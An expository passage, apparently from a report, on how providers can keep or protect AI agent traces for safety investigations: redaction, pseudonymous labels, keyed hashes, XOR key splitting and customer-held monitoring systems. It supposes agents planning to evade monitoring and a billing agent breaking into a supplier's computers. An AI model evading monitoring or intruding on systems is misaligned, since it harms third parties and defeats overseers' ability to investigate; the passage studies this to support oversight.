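Redaction works better for some kinds of private information than for others. OpenAI (2025) described a tool called Privacy Filter, which finds and masks names, telephone numbers and email addresses in training data. It is meant to distinguish a company's public address from a private person's. A similar tool could process traces, but if it missed 1% of sensitive items, a trace with 20 of them would have an 18% chance of keeping at least one. The tool might also leave in the guess about a divorce, which could identify the customer to anyone who knew the family.

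A provider can preserve more evidence by replacing each person's name with a consistent label, such as "Customer 7". An investigator could then tell that the agent had used the same person's records twice. EU law still treats such text as personal data if someone can reconnect the label to the person. The provider could also store a keyed hash instead of a password. This is a code computed from the password and a secret key. An investigator who suspected that the agent had used a particular password could compute its code and check for a match.

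Published totals let outsiders follow trends without reading any private text. A provider could report how many runs in 10,000 contained a plan to evade monitoring. But outsiders could not check whether the provider had classified the runs correctly, and the provider could not check either once it had deleted the traces. Providers would also need to be careful with totals for small groups, because a total of one for a particular hospital would point to a single session.

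### Who holds the keys

Encrypted copies preserve the most evidence, so their privacy depends on who can decrypt them. A provider could divide the key *k* for each trace between itself and the customer. It would generate a random string *a* as long as the key and compute

*b* = *k* ⊕ *a*,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the bits of the two strings differ and 0 wherever they match. The provider would keep *a*, send *b* to the customer and destroy *k*. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but combining them with the same operation recovers it. Destroying either string would make the trace permanently unreadable.

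OpenAI and Anthropic have announced systems that give customers similar control. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps content in storage that the customer controls. Another version, still in development in August, keeps it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. The customer can then share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal. By November, OpenAI's terms listed the version that uses customer-controlled storage as a form of zero retention.

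Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also let customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic there and send flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. This suits a bank whose rules restrict who may see certain records, but it means the people investigating an alert may work for the organisation that caused it.

Neither announcement mentions reasoning text. If the stored records include it in readable form, customers would get text that both companies otherwise withhold. Without it, the billing company's staff would have to investigate a flag using only prompts, answers and actions.

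DeepLearning.AI's article objects that the company's software can still read the data even if employees cannot, because it has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the customer stores it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali describes technical ways to enforce limits on this access. One is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Another is remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what software is running before releasing a key. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

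Incidents are especially difficult to investigate when the victim is not the company that holds the reasoning text. Suppose the billing agent breaks into a supplier's computers. The supplier wants to know why, but the billing company controls the stored text and may fear a lawsuit. OpenAI would know only the category and severity of an alert, if there was one. A court could order the billing company to produce the text, but only if the supplier identified the company before the storage period ended.
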